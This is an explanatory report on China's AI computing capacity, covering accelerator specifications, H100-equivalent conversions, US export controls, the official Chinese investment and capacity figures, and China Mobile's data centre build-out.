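# China's state-funded AI infrastructure and the accelerator clusters of Chinese firms

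## Background on accelerators, clusters and export controls

China is the largest user of computing power for artificial intelligence after the United States. How much computing power it has, and where it comes from, is not settled. The Chinese government publishes capacity totals, but in units that do not convert easily into chips. Chipmakers disclose revenue more often than shipments, smugglers do not disclose their sales, and cloud companies rarely say who rents their machines. Outside researchers therefore build estimates from company accounts, tender documents and press reports. One of the fullest is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. It estimates that China has computing power equal to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

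Chinese firms have four sources of AI chips. Some Chinese companies, chiefly Huawei, design their own. Foreign makers, mainly Nvidia, sell chips to Chinese buyers legally, either under a US government licence or because the chips fall below the threshold for needing one. Smugglers bring in chips that US rules bar from export to China. Chinese firms also own or rent machines in Malaysia and elsewhere outside China and use them over a network, which is called remote access. ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies, and calls its estimate of remote access "the mother of all uncertainties".

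### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models require. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and running it means multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, and Chinese documents count accelerators as "cards".

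The accelerator that buyers call a chip is an assembly of several parts. The logic die is the piece of silicon that contains the arithmetic units. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's weights and feed them to the die. The package, a base with very fine wiring, connects the two so closely that terabytes of data can pass between them each second. A shortage of any one part limits production, so a country with plenty of dies but little HBM can make few accelerators.

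One package can hold several dies, which causes counting errors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. The research group Epoch AI noticed that he had counted both dies in every package, so the figure corresponded to 3 million chips in the usual sense. Huawei's Ascend 910C also combines two dies, so mistaking a count of dies for a count of 910Cs doubles the true number.

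Factories make dies by printing circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Each generation of this technique is called a process node and has a label in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The label once described a real dimension on the chip but now mainly ranks the generations. A smaller node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces the Siyuan 590 accelerator for the Beijing designer Cambricon. Epoch AI rates the process used as broadly equivalent to the 7 nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's H100 is made on a newer TSMC node.

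Large models do not fit on one accelerator. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes thirteen chips. Training, the process of making the model from data, needs far more memory and arithmetic, so developers spread it over thousands of chips that must exchange results after every step. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Nvidia's NVLink moves up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, while the common PCIe 4.0 connection moves 64, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A cluster is a large group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work on one job. The Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) therefore argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel*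 that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match American training runs, and that the national total is secondary.

Inference, the running of a finished model for users, depends more on memory speed than training does. In training, the chips process large batches of text together, so each weight read from memory is used in many calculations, and speed is limited by arithmetic and the links between chips. In inference, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for every token. Suppose an H100 holds 80 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each, or 40 billion parameters. Reading them all once at its memory speed of 3,300 gigabytes a second takes about 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, roughly two operations per parameter, takes less than a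 tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users with each reading, but memory speed often remains the limit, especially with long texts.

### Measuring computing power

Reports give the size of a cluster, or of a country's stock of accelerators, as a number of chips, megawatts of power, or arithmetic speed.

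Counting chips is the simplest and crudest way to measure computing capacity. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and foreign clouds. About 1.9 million of these were H20s or the related B20, weak chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk, whose counts are lower, estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 of the older, much faster H800. Although there are about thirteen times as many H20s as H800s in this estimate, their combined arithmetic speed is less than twice that of the H800s.

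Power is a useful measure of a cluster because outsiders can sometimes see it in building permits or the size of a substation. However, power figures differ in what they include. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) multiplies the number of chips by the rated watts of each and excludes servers and buildings, whereas a data centre's own figure commonly covers cooling and the rest of the site. The generation of chip also matters, because new accelerators do far more computation per megawatt than old ones.

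Arithmetic speed is the measure closest to what a buyer pays for. The usual unit for one chip is the TFLOP/s, a trillion operations a second; Chinese official totals use EFLOPS, a million times larger. A chip's rated speed depends on numerical precision. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers typically processes them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so it has two valid ratings. CSIS credits each H100 with 4 petaflops (4,000 TFLOP/s), while Blablová and Rahman list 989 TFLOP/s. The larger figure matches Nvidia's rating for 8-bit numbers, doubled again for "sparse" tables, in which the chip can skip many of the entries. A comparison between countries that mixes these ratings can be wrong by a factor of four even if the chip counts are correct.

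To avoid this, researchers convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak 8-bit speed, excluding any speedup from sparsity, divided by that of one H100. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI assumes that it is double the 16-bit rating, as it is for the H100. The 8-bit ratio is then the same as the 16-bit ratio, which is 752 TFLOP/s for the 910C divided by 989 for the H100, or 0.76 H100e. Some sources rate the 910C at 780 or 800 TFLOP/s, which would raise the result to about 0.8.

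The H20's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is easiest to calculate from total processing performance, a figure in US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H20 scores 2,368 and the H100 scores 15,824 (989 × 16), so an H20 equals about 0.15 H100e. A single 910C therefore equals about five H20s.

The specifications below come from Blablová and Rahman, and the two H100e columns follow by division.

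| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | H100e | Memory speed (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Chip power (W) | H100e per megawatt of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 1,500 | 600 | 400 | 790 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1.00 | 3,300 | 900 | 700 | 1,430 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 2.28 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,280 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 0.76 | 3,200 | 540 | 700 | 1,090 |

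The H100e doesn't account for memory, links or software, so it can understate how useful a chip like the H20 is for inference. The H20 is rated at 0.15 H100e, less than half the rating of the A100, a chip from 2020. But Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory relative to its arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. In the example of the 40-billion-parameter model, the H100 spends 24 milliseconds per token reading its memory. Even at 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, the calculation for each token would take only about half a millisecond. H20s are therefore of little use to a company that wants to train a large model but very useful for serving millions of chatbot users.

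The measure can also overstate a chip's performance. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance in tests by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compared with 76% based on specifications.

### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence for which destinations. Its Commerce Control List describes controlled items by their technical properties. Its Entity List names organisations that sellers need a licence to supply, even with many goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019. The controls also apply to production outside the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can fall under US law, so TSMC cannot freely make advanced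 accelerators for Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first limits aimed at AI chips in October 2022, citing Chinese military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800. The bureau gives the example that 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both reach this threshold. The A100 met both conditions, with a value of 4,992 and links that run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. The same rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List and put new controls on chipmaking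 equipment.

The export controls covered only chips that met both the arithmetic-speed and link-speed conditions, so a chipmaker could avoid them by staying below either threshold. Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip links of the A100 and H100, left their arithmetic speed roughly unchanged, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

The bureau closed that route in October 2023. The new rule dropped link speed as a criterion, as the National Law Review notes, and judged chips by total processing performance. It also added a test of performance density, which divides that score by the area of the die. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the changes were meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones, as they had been able to do before. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368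 was just under the 2,400 threshold for chips of its density. The rule set no limit on memory speed, so Nvidia could combine limited processing performance with fast memory in the H20. This unusual balance causes much of the difficulty in counting the chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might reach China, and to sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The bureau said it was worried that Chinese firms would set up servers abroad and train their models there. Chinese firms could still, for the most part, rent chips from foreign owners. To address this, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with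 more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,824 per chip, that is about 758 H100s.

Chips above the control threshold can still be exported if the US government grants a licence. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made conditional sales of the H200 possible, though that chip has nine times the processing power of the control threshold, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A separate rule in December 2024 placed controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

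### The Chinese planning bodies

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's central planning agency. It drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments. With other agencies, it also approved the hub regions where China concentrates its data centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and electronics and publishes statistics on computing capacity. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 under the NDRC, coordinates data policy and the national computing network, a scheme that CSIS likens to an electrical grid for computing power.

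The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, sits above the ministries. State media identified Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as its head in June 2024. These agencies set targets and choose locations, while state-owned telecom companies, local governments and private firms construct the buildings and buy the chips.

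## Reading the official figures for investment and capacity

Between June and September 2026, the press reported three sums for Chinese computing: 2 trillion, 4 trillion and 3.8 trillion yuan. They measure different things, though they look like successive versions of one budget. The 2 trillion comes from an unpublished draft plan for state-backed data centres. The 4 trillion is a forecast of direct investment in computing networks, most of it by companies. The 3.8 trillion is a planning figure for all telecom and internet infrastructure, including mobile base stations. Much of this spending overlaps, so adding the three sums would count some of the money more than once.

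### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The 2 trillion yuan figure comes from Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on 9 June 2026. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about that much over five years on a national network of data centres. State telecom companies would run most of the sites, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. Government bonds and state investment funds would provide most of the money, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The figure excludes private firms' own spending, such as that of Alibaba and Tencent. The sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

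A day later, Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the number to January 2025. That month, three agencies released the NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025). Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, told reporters that "data infrastructure" would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion over five years, as Fan reported in *National data infra design underway* (2025). The state news agency Xinhua, covering the same briefing, attributed the number to a preliminary industry estimate.

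Trivium's explanation is plausible, since the amount, the five-year period and the lead agency match. But the two descriptions differ on who pays and what the money covers. The January 2025 estimate included investment from any source and covered networks, data security and data-sharing systems as well as computing. Bloomberg's sources described data centres paid for mainly by the state, with the big private firms left out. Either planners reused the old figure for a new plan, or Bloomberg's sources mistook the old forecast for a new spending plan. By the end of July, the NDRC had published nothing that settled the question. According to a repost on Webull of its July briefing, it was still drawing up the plans for the individual networks.

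### The 4 trillion yuan forecast

On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said that computing networks were expected to receive 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan in new direct* (2026). Jiang added that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes the 4 trillion estimate to "relevant institutions", a detail missing from Xinhua's English report. The NDRC was therefore passing on a forecast, not announcing a budget, and no agency has to meet the number.

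The forecast probably covers more than data centres. In *织就算力一张网* (2026), a newspaper feature on the programme, Yu Xiaoyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Macroeconomic Research, divides the building of computing networks into four parts: producing computing power, transmitting and scheduling it, supplying energy for it, and applying it in industry. If the 4 trillion follows this division, some of it will go on power supply, optical fibre and software, and only the rest on buildings and accelerators.

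Computing is one of the "Six Networks", an infrastructure programme through which the government hopes to raise domestic demand. The others are water, the power grid, next-generation communications, urban underground pipelines and logistics. In May an NDRC official put expected investment at more than 5 trillion yuan for the grid and about 5 trillion for pipelines, as Xu reported in *NDRC* (2026). Adding computing brings the total for these three networks to about 14 trillion yuan, or $2.1 trillion. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* gives about $1 trillion for all six, so its figure must cover a shorter period or a narrower set of projects.

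A second 5 trillion yuan figure comes from Bloomberg, whose sources said that integrating the power grid with the data centre plan could raise the plan's total to at least that much. The NDRC's 5 trillion yuan is for the national grid alone, including rural lines unrelated to AI.

### The 3.8 trillion yuan indicator

In September MIIT published its five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). Its table of main indicators lists cumulative investment in information infrastructure as 3.8 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030, compared with 3.7 trillion for the previous five years. A note limits the figure to telecom carriers and internet companies above a certain size. The plan includes 500,000 new base stations for an upgraded form of 5G, about a million ports for faster fibre broadband, satellites and data centres. It doesn't give a separate investment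 figure for computing.

The 3.8 trillion yuan figure is easy to misread as state spending. An English summary on a Hangzhou government website, *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, opens by saying that "China will invest" the sum, but the figure is expected company spending. By coincidence, the same table in the plan also gives 3.8 trillion yuan as the industry's revenue for 2025, so readers could confuse the two figures.

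MIIT's figure for all information infrastructure is lower than the NDRC's figure for computing networks alone, and neither total is part of the other. This is probably because the two agencies count different investors. MIIT's figure covers carriers and larger internet companies. The NDRC's has no such limit, so it can include local governments, power companies, and manufacturers or banks that build their own data centres.

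MIIT's plan calls for investment to rise by less than 3% from one five-year period to the next, while AI computing capacity grows sixfold. For both to happen, carriers and internet companies would have to move money from mobile and broadband networks into computing, get far more computing for each yuan, or leave much of the construction to investors whose spending MIIT doesn't count.

### Where the money comes from

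Bloomberg's sources describe government debt and state funds as the main source of funding, while the NDRC describes companies as the main source. Part of the difference arises because Bloomberg's figure excludes the large private firms. The rest depends on how one classifies money that reaches a project through a state-owned company or bank.

The most direct form of state money is the ultra-long special government bond. The central government sells these bonds, which usually run for more than ten years, and reserves the proceeds for specific purposes. In 2025 it planned to issue 1.3 trillion yuan of them for uses ranging from transport projects to subsidies for household appliances. If bonds covered half of a data centre programme costing 400 billion yuan a year, the programme would take up about 15% of an issue that size. The government could afford this, but data centres would compete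 for the money with many other uses.

Bloomberg doesn't name the state funds that would contribute. One candidate is the national AI industry fund, whose 60 billion yuan ($8.8 billion) equals 3% of the reported 2 trillion yuan plan. Another is the third phase of the state semiconductor fund, known as the "Big Fund", with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($51 billion). Both buy stakes in companies. The Big Fund mainly supports chipmakers and their suppliers, so it may increase the supply of domestic accelerators without paying for any data centres. It also invests in the AI fund, so adding the two together would count some of the money twice.

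State-owned banks provide much larger sums. In 2025 China's policy banks, which lend in support of government aims, began using a new financing instrument for favoured projects. The Export-Import Bank of China used its share to support more than 150 projects in AI and the digital economy, which received more than 40% of the total, according to China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* (2025). "Digital economy" is a broad category, and the data don't show how much of this money went into computing.

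Local governments add smaller amounts. The city of Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, set up an industrial fund of 2 billion yuan and has paid out 1.085 billion, mainly for power and computing infrastructure (张 and 徐, 2026). The city also subsidises computing and electricity. These subsidies lower companies' costs but do not appear as state money in any national investment total.

That leaves company spending, which the NDRC calls the main part. In Chinese policy documents, this can include spending by state-owned companies. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) called for more "social capital" in computing. According to a note in the English translation, the term covers any funding outside government budgets, including investment by state-owned enterprises and state-run banks. When state-controlled China Mobile buys servers with its own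 revenue, that counts as company spending.

"State-directed" describes the programme as a whole better than "state-funded". The government sets the direction and makes borrowing cheaper, but the NDRC expects companies, some of them state-owned, to provide most of the 4 trillion yuan. "State-funded" would be a fair description of the draft plan that Bloomberg reported, if officials adopt it in that form. That plan would make up half of the 4 trillion yuan if all of it is included in that figure, which no official has confirmed.

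### Comparison with American spending

The table spreads each total evenly over five years and converts it at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The last column compares the result with what four American companies expect to spend in 2026.

| Total | What it is | Main payers | Per year | Share of US firms' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan (June) | Unpublished draft for state-backed data centres | Central government and state funds | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | 8% |
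| 4 trillion yuan (July) | Forecast for computing networks | Companies, state-owned and private | 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) | 16% |
| 3.8 trillion yuan (September) | Planning indicator for all information infrastructure | Telecom carriers and larger internet companies | 760 billion yuan ($112 billion) | 15% |

Trivium made this comparison in June for the 2 trillion yuan plan. It compared about $60 billion a year with the $760 billion it expected large US cloud companies to spend in 2026. The companies' latest guidance is slightly lower. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $135–145 billion for Meta and $170 billion for Microsoft, a total of $720–740 billion. The table uses the midpoint of $730 billion.

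The 4 trillion yuan figure is the fairest of the three to compare with the American figure, because both include company spending. Adding the budgets of Alibaba or Tencent to it would therefore count them twice. Those budgets can be added to the 2 trillion yuan plan, which excludes them.

Even so, the ratio of about one to six is rough. The Chinese figure is a national forecast that probably includes energy and software. The American figure covers only four companies but includes their spending worldwide and outside AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. Chinese investment will also probably rise over the five years, so dividing the total evenly overstates 2026 and understates 2030. Bloomberg adds that data centres cost less to build in China, where labour, components and construction are cheaper. None of this accounts for a gap of that size. According to Fitzgerald, the four American companies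 spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as the $588 billion that the NDRC expects for Chinese computing networks over five years.

### The official capacity series

Investment totals give little idea of how many machines are already running. The main official source for that is MIIT's figure for "intelligent computing capacity", the part of China's computing power that is suited to AI. The 2023 action plan separates it from general-purpose computing and from supercomputers, and describes intelligent computing centres as sites that use GPUs and similar chips for AI work. The figure measures what the machines could do at their rated speed, so it counts idle accelerators in full.

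MIIT officials now announce China's intelligent computing capacity every quarter. They gave 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and the five-year plan gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of that year. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the figure for March 2026, and Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives the one for June. The latest figure, for the end of September 2026, is 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146% in a year, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). The September 2025 figure is missing from this series, but that growth rate implies about 1,054 EFLOPS (2,592 ÷ 2.46).

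| End of | Capacity (EFLOPS) | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |
| December 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 7,208 |

Reported capacity grew unusually fast in the last quarter of 2025, by about 536 EFLOPS, the equivalent of 710,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Some of this growth was surely real. The number of standard server racks in use across all Chinese data centres rose from 10.85 million in June 2025 to 13.73 million in December. But MIIT may also have gathered year-end reports from sites it had previously missed, and the published figures don't distinguish new machines from existing ones counted for the first time.

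That quarter also inflates the headline growth rates. June's 177% and September's 146% both measure growth from a date before the jump to a date after it. Between December 2025 and September 2026, capacity rose by 63%, or about 92% at an annual rate. This is still very fast, but the next year-on-year figures will be much lower unless building speeds up again.

Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave a different total for June 2026 of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), 50.9% more than at the end of 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That growth rate implies 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which matches MIIT's figure, but the two June totals differ by 215 EFLOPS, or 10%. Any estimate that depends on the official series should therefore carry an error margin of at least 10%.

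The 2030 target requires slower growth than China has achieved so far in 2026. Going from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS in five years takes growth of about 44% a year. Capacity has grown faster than that in 2026, so the rate needed from the end of September onwards is only about 37%. If China added 407 EFLOPS every quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would reach about 9,500 EFLOPS after the remaining 17 quarters, at the end of 2030.

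### Why the 2024 figure does not fit

A much smaller number often appears for the end of 2024. According to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025), China then had 280 EFLOPS of computing power in total, of which 90 EFLOPS was intelligent computing. If the 90 EFLOPS belonged to the series above, AI capacity would have grown almost ninefold in the next six months and more than seventeenfold in a year. In June 2025 it would also have been nearly three times China's total computing power the previous December.

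The figures differ in numerical precision. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), an annual report on digital development, labels the 280 EFLOPS total "FP32", meaning operations on 32-bit numbers. The 90 is a share of that total, so it must be a 32-bit figure too. The agency's next report gave 1.59 million PFLOPS for the end of 2025, which equals MIIT's 1,590 EFLOPS, and labelled it "FP16", or 16-bit, as 高 notes in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). Xinhua also labels the June 2026 figure of 2,185 EFLOPS "FP16". The September dispatch doesn't specify a precision, but MIIT's growth rate for that month makes sense only if the series still uses the same one.

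The 2023 action plan uses the same unit as the older figures. It aimed for 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35%, or 105 EFLOPS. The 90 EFLOPS reported for 2024 was 32% of the total, well in line with that target. Most of the gap between the 105 targeted and the 1,590 reported for 2025 comes from the change in unit, so the figures don't show that China reached fifteen times its target.

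No single factor converts the old series into the new one, because chips differ in how much they gain from lower precision. Nvidia rates its A100 at 19.5 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 for 16-bit, a ratio of 16. It rates the H20 at 44 and 148, a ratio of 3.4. The machines behind the 90 EFLOPS would have come to 1,440 EFLOPS in 16-bit terms if they had all been A100s, and about 300 if they had all been H20s. The actual mix was somewhere in between but is unknown, so a growth chart that uses the 16-bit series should start in 2025.

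### Converting the official total into H100-equivalents

The official total for June 2026 is 2,185 EFLOPS, or 2,185 million TFLOP/s. Dividing it by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOP/s gives 2.21 million H100e. If the official total were an 8-bit figure, the divisor would be about 1,979 TFLOP/s and the result would be 1.10 million H100e.

The FP16 label means that 2.21 million is the right figure, provided that the other chips also double their speed at 8 bits, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rating instead would halve the estimate of China's capacity, and using CSIS's rating of 4,000 TFLOP/s would reduce it to 0.55 million.

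On the correct basis, the September 2026 total of 2,592 EFLOPS equals 2.62 million H100e, and the 2030 target equals 9.9 million. The two official counts for June differ by 10%, or about 217,000 H100e. The conversion also allows a rough check on the investment forecast. Reaching the target means adding 8.3 million H100e between 2026 and 2030. If the forecast 4 trillion yuan pays for that, each H100e costs about $71,000, including its share of buildings, power supply and networks.

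Different numbers and types of chips can add up to the same H100e total. The June figure of 2.21 million H100e for China could consist of 2.9 million Ascend 910Cs or nearly 15 million H20s.

The September total is close to ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million H100e, but the two totals may cover different machines, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them, and a count of capacity inside China should not include machines that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia.

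## Who builds and runs the state-backed data centres, and how fully they are used

MIIT's capacity totals cover every owner, from the state carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) to Alibaba and small municipal computing centres, so judging how much of that capacity the state controls requires looking at individual projects. The state's role is largest at the start of a project, when planners pick the region and local governments supply land and power. A state carrier often constructs the building, but the accelerators inside may well belong to a private tenant.

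### From a siting plan to a working data centre

Central planners choose which regions host the data centres under the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which the government launched in February 2022. Most demand for computing comes from the developed east, while the west has spare land, cool weather and plenty of wind and solar power. The programme steers data centres and their workloads west. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) groups it with earlier national schemes that move water, electricity and gas across the country.

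The programme has eight hubs. Four serve big population centres: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The others are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. The hubs contain ten "data centre clusters", including Zhongwei in Ningxia, Qingyang in Gansu and Gui'an in Guizhou. A cluster in this sense is a district with many separate data centres, not a group of accelerators that can work on one job. The current layout also has three "computing-electricity coordination zones", according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Coordination here means placing computing where wind and solar power are abundant.

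The eight hubs have received little direct investment for such a well-known programme. Hanso reports 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, or roughly 19 billion a year since the launch. The draft plan that Bloomberg described in 2026 would spend about twenty times as much each year.

Local governments compete for projects by offering land, cheap electricity and subsidies. In Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, provincial officials lead the working groups that oversee construction. Towns and counties have also joined the competition. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that a computing park costing 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) is planned for a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, and is due to be completed by 2030.

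Many kinds of investor pay for the buildings, and a site inside a national hub can be entirely private. Hanso's list of investors in the hubs includes all three state carriers, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, several state banks and the appliance maker Midea. Amazon's cloud business is in Ningxia. In Inner Mongolia, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up by mid-2026, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily.

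The Jiashan centre, in a county bordering Shanghai, is an example of a carrier project. China Mobile put 5 billion yuan into its first phase, which began running in June 2026 and has room for 50,000 accelerators, according to *AI时代的铺路人，中国移动的算力使命* (司库财经, 2026). Chen gives the first phase a capacity of 15,000 petaflops. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 15,200 H100e, or 20,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, so well under half of the 50,000 places may be full. The cost would then be about 250,000 yuan ($37,000) per 910C, including each chip's share of the building. Chen's wording suggests that the 5 billion yuan may also cover a second phase of the same size, which would halve the cost per chip.

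Once a centre is running, the carrier can rent customers space and power for their own machines, or accelerators that it has bought. It can sell directly or through the national computing service platform, an online marketplace that is gradually linking local platforms across 31 provincial-level regions. China Daily reports that the platform has more than 10,000 business users, 200 providers and 2,000 products, though these figures don't measure how much computing the users buy.

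Capacity figures for individual districts are not always comparable with the official national total. Hanso's figures for the computing power of eight hub areas, mostly from the end of 2024, add up to 278 EFLOPS. The official 32-bit total for the whole country at that date was 280, even though Hanso's list leaves out Beijing, Shanghai and most other provinces. Several of the local figures must therefore use 16-bit ratings, as Ningxia's explicitly does. Hanso considers Zhongwei's target of 800 EFLOPS by 2027 unfeasible. That target, also a 16-bit figure, would equal almost a third of the national total for September 2026.

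### What the state carriers own and spend

China Mobile had 112.7 EFLOPS of AI computing at 16 bits in mid-2026, according to 张 (2026), in *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%*. That is about 114,000 H100e, or about 5% of the national total. China Mobile's capacity includes several clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators, 12 regional centres and 1,500 "edge" nodes (small sites close to users), according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026).

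A November 2026 column by 司库财经 puts China Mobile's computing capacity at 73.8 EFLOPS and the national total at 782 EFLOPS. MIIT's national figure was already 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, so both of the column's figures are probably more than a year out of date.

China Mobile's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was 61 billion yuan. Spending on computing rose by 6.5 billion from a year earlier to 15.6 billion, while spending on communications networks fell by 4.1 billion, according to 钛媒体's *中国移动上半年资本开支610亿元，算力投入大幅加码、通信网投入收缩* (2026). 中财网's *中国移动算力签单暴增 新旧动能转换加速* (2026) gives 15.6 billion as the company's entire capital expenditure, which understates it by three quarters. China Unicom (2026) spent 24.1 billion yuan in the same six months, 37% of it (about 8.9 billion) on computing. Its computing spending rose by more than 80%.

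These sums are small next to the national plans. If China Telecom spent as much on computing as China Mobile did, the three carriers spent about 40 billion yuan in half a year, or 80 billion a year at that pace. That is a fifth of the annual spending implied by the reported 2 trillion yuan plan and a tenth of that implied by the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan forecast.

China Mobile plans to increase its investment in computing to 100 billion yuan in 2027, according to 财新网's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026). Its original total budget for 2026 was 136.6 billion yuan, with over 37% of network investment going to computing and AI, according to Quartr's *China Mobile (941) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Computing would therefore get no more than about 50 billion yuan in 2026, and the 2027 figure would be roughly double that. The Caixin article (财新网) also gives a figure of 500 billion yuan for total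 investment in 2027, more than three times the 2026 budget. That figure is either a mistake or covers much more than the company's own capital expenditure.

### What 7 gigawatts "contracted" means

In September 2026 China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, told a conference that the company's AI data centres had a total "signed scale" (签约规模) of more than 7 gigawatts, according to 每经网's *中国移动总经理陈扬帆：适度超前建强算力基础设施 AIDC总签约规模超7GW* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) translated the phrase as "contracted scale". The term refers to data centre capacity, measured by power, that is under agreement with customers. Some of this capacity may already be in service, but much of it does not exist yet.

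| China Mobile's AI data centres | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total contracted, September 2026 | over 7 GW | 每经网 |
| Newly contracted, first half of 2026 | 5 GW | 中财网 |
| Planned delivery during 2026 | 1.5 GW | Citi |
| Contracted for 2027 | up to 3.5 GW | Citi |

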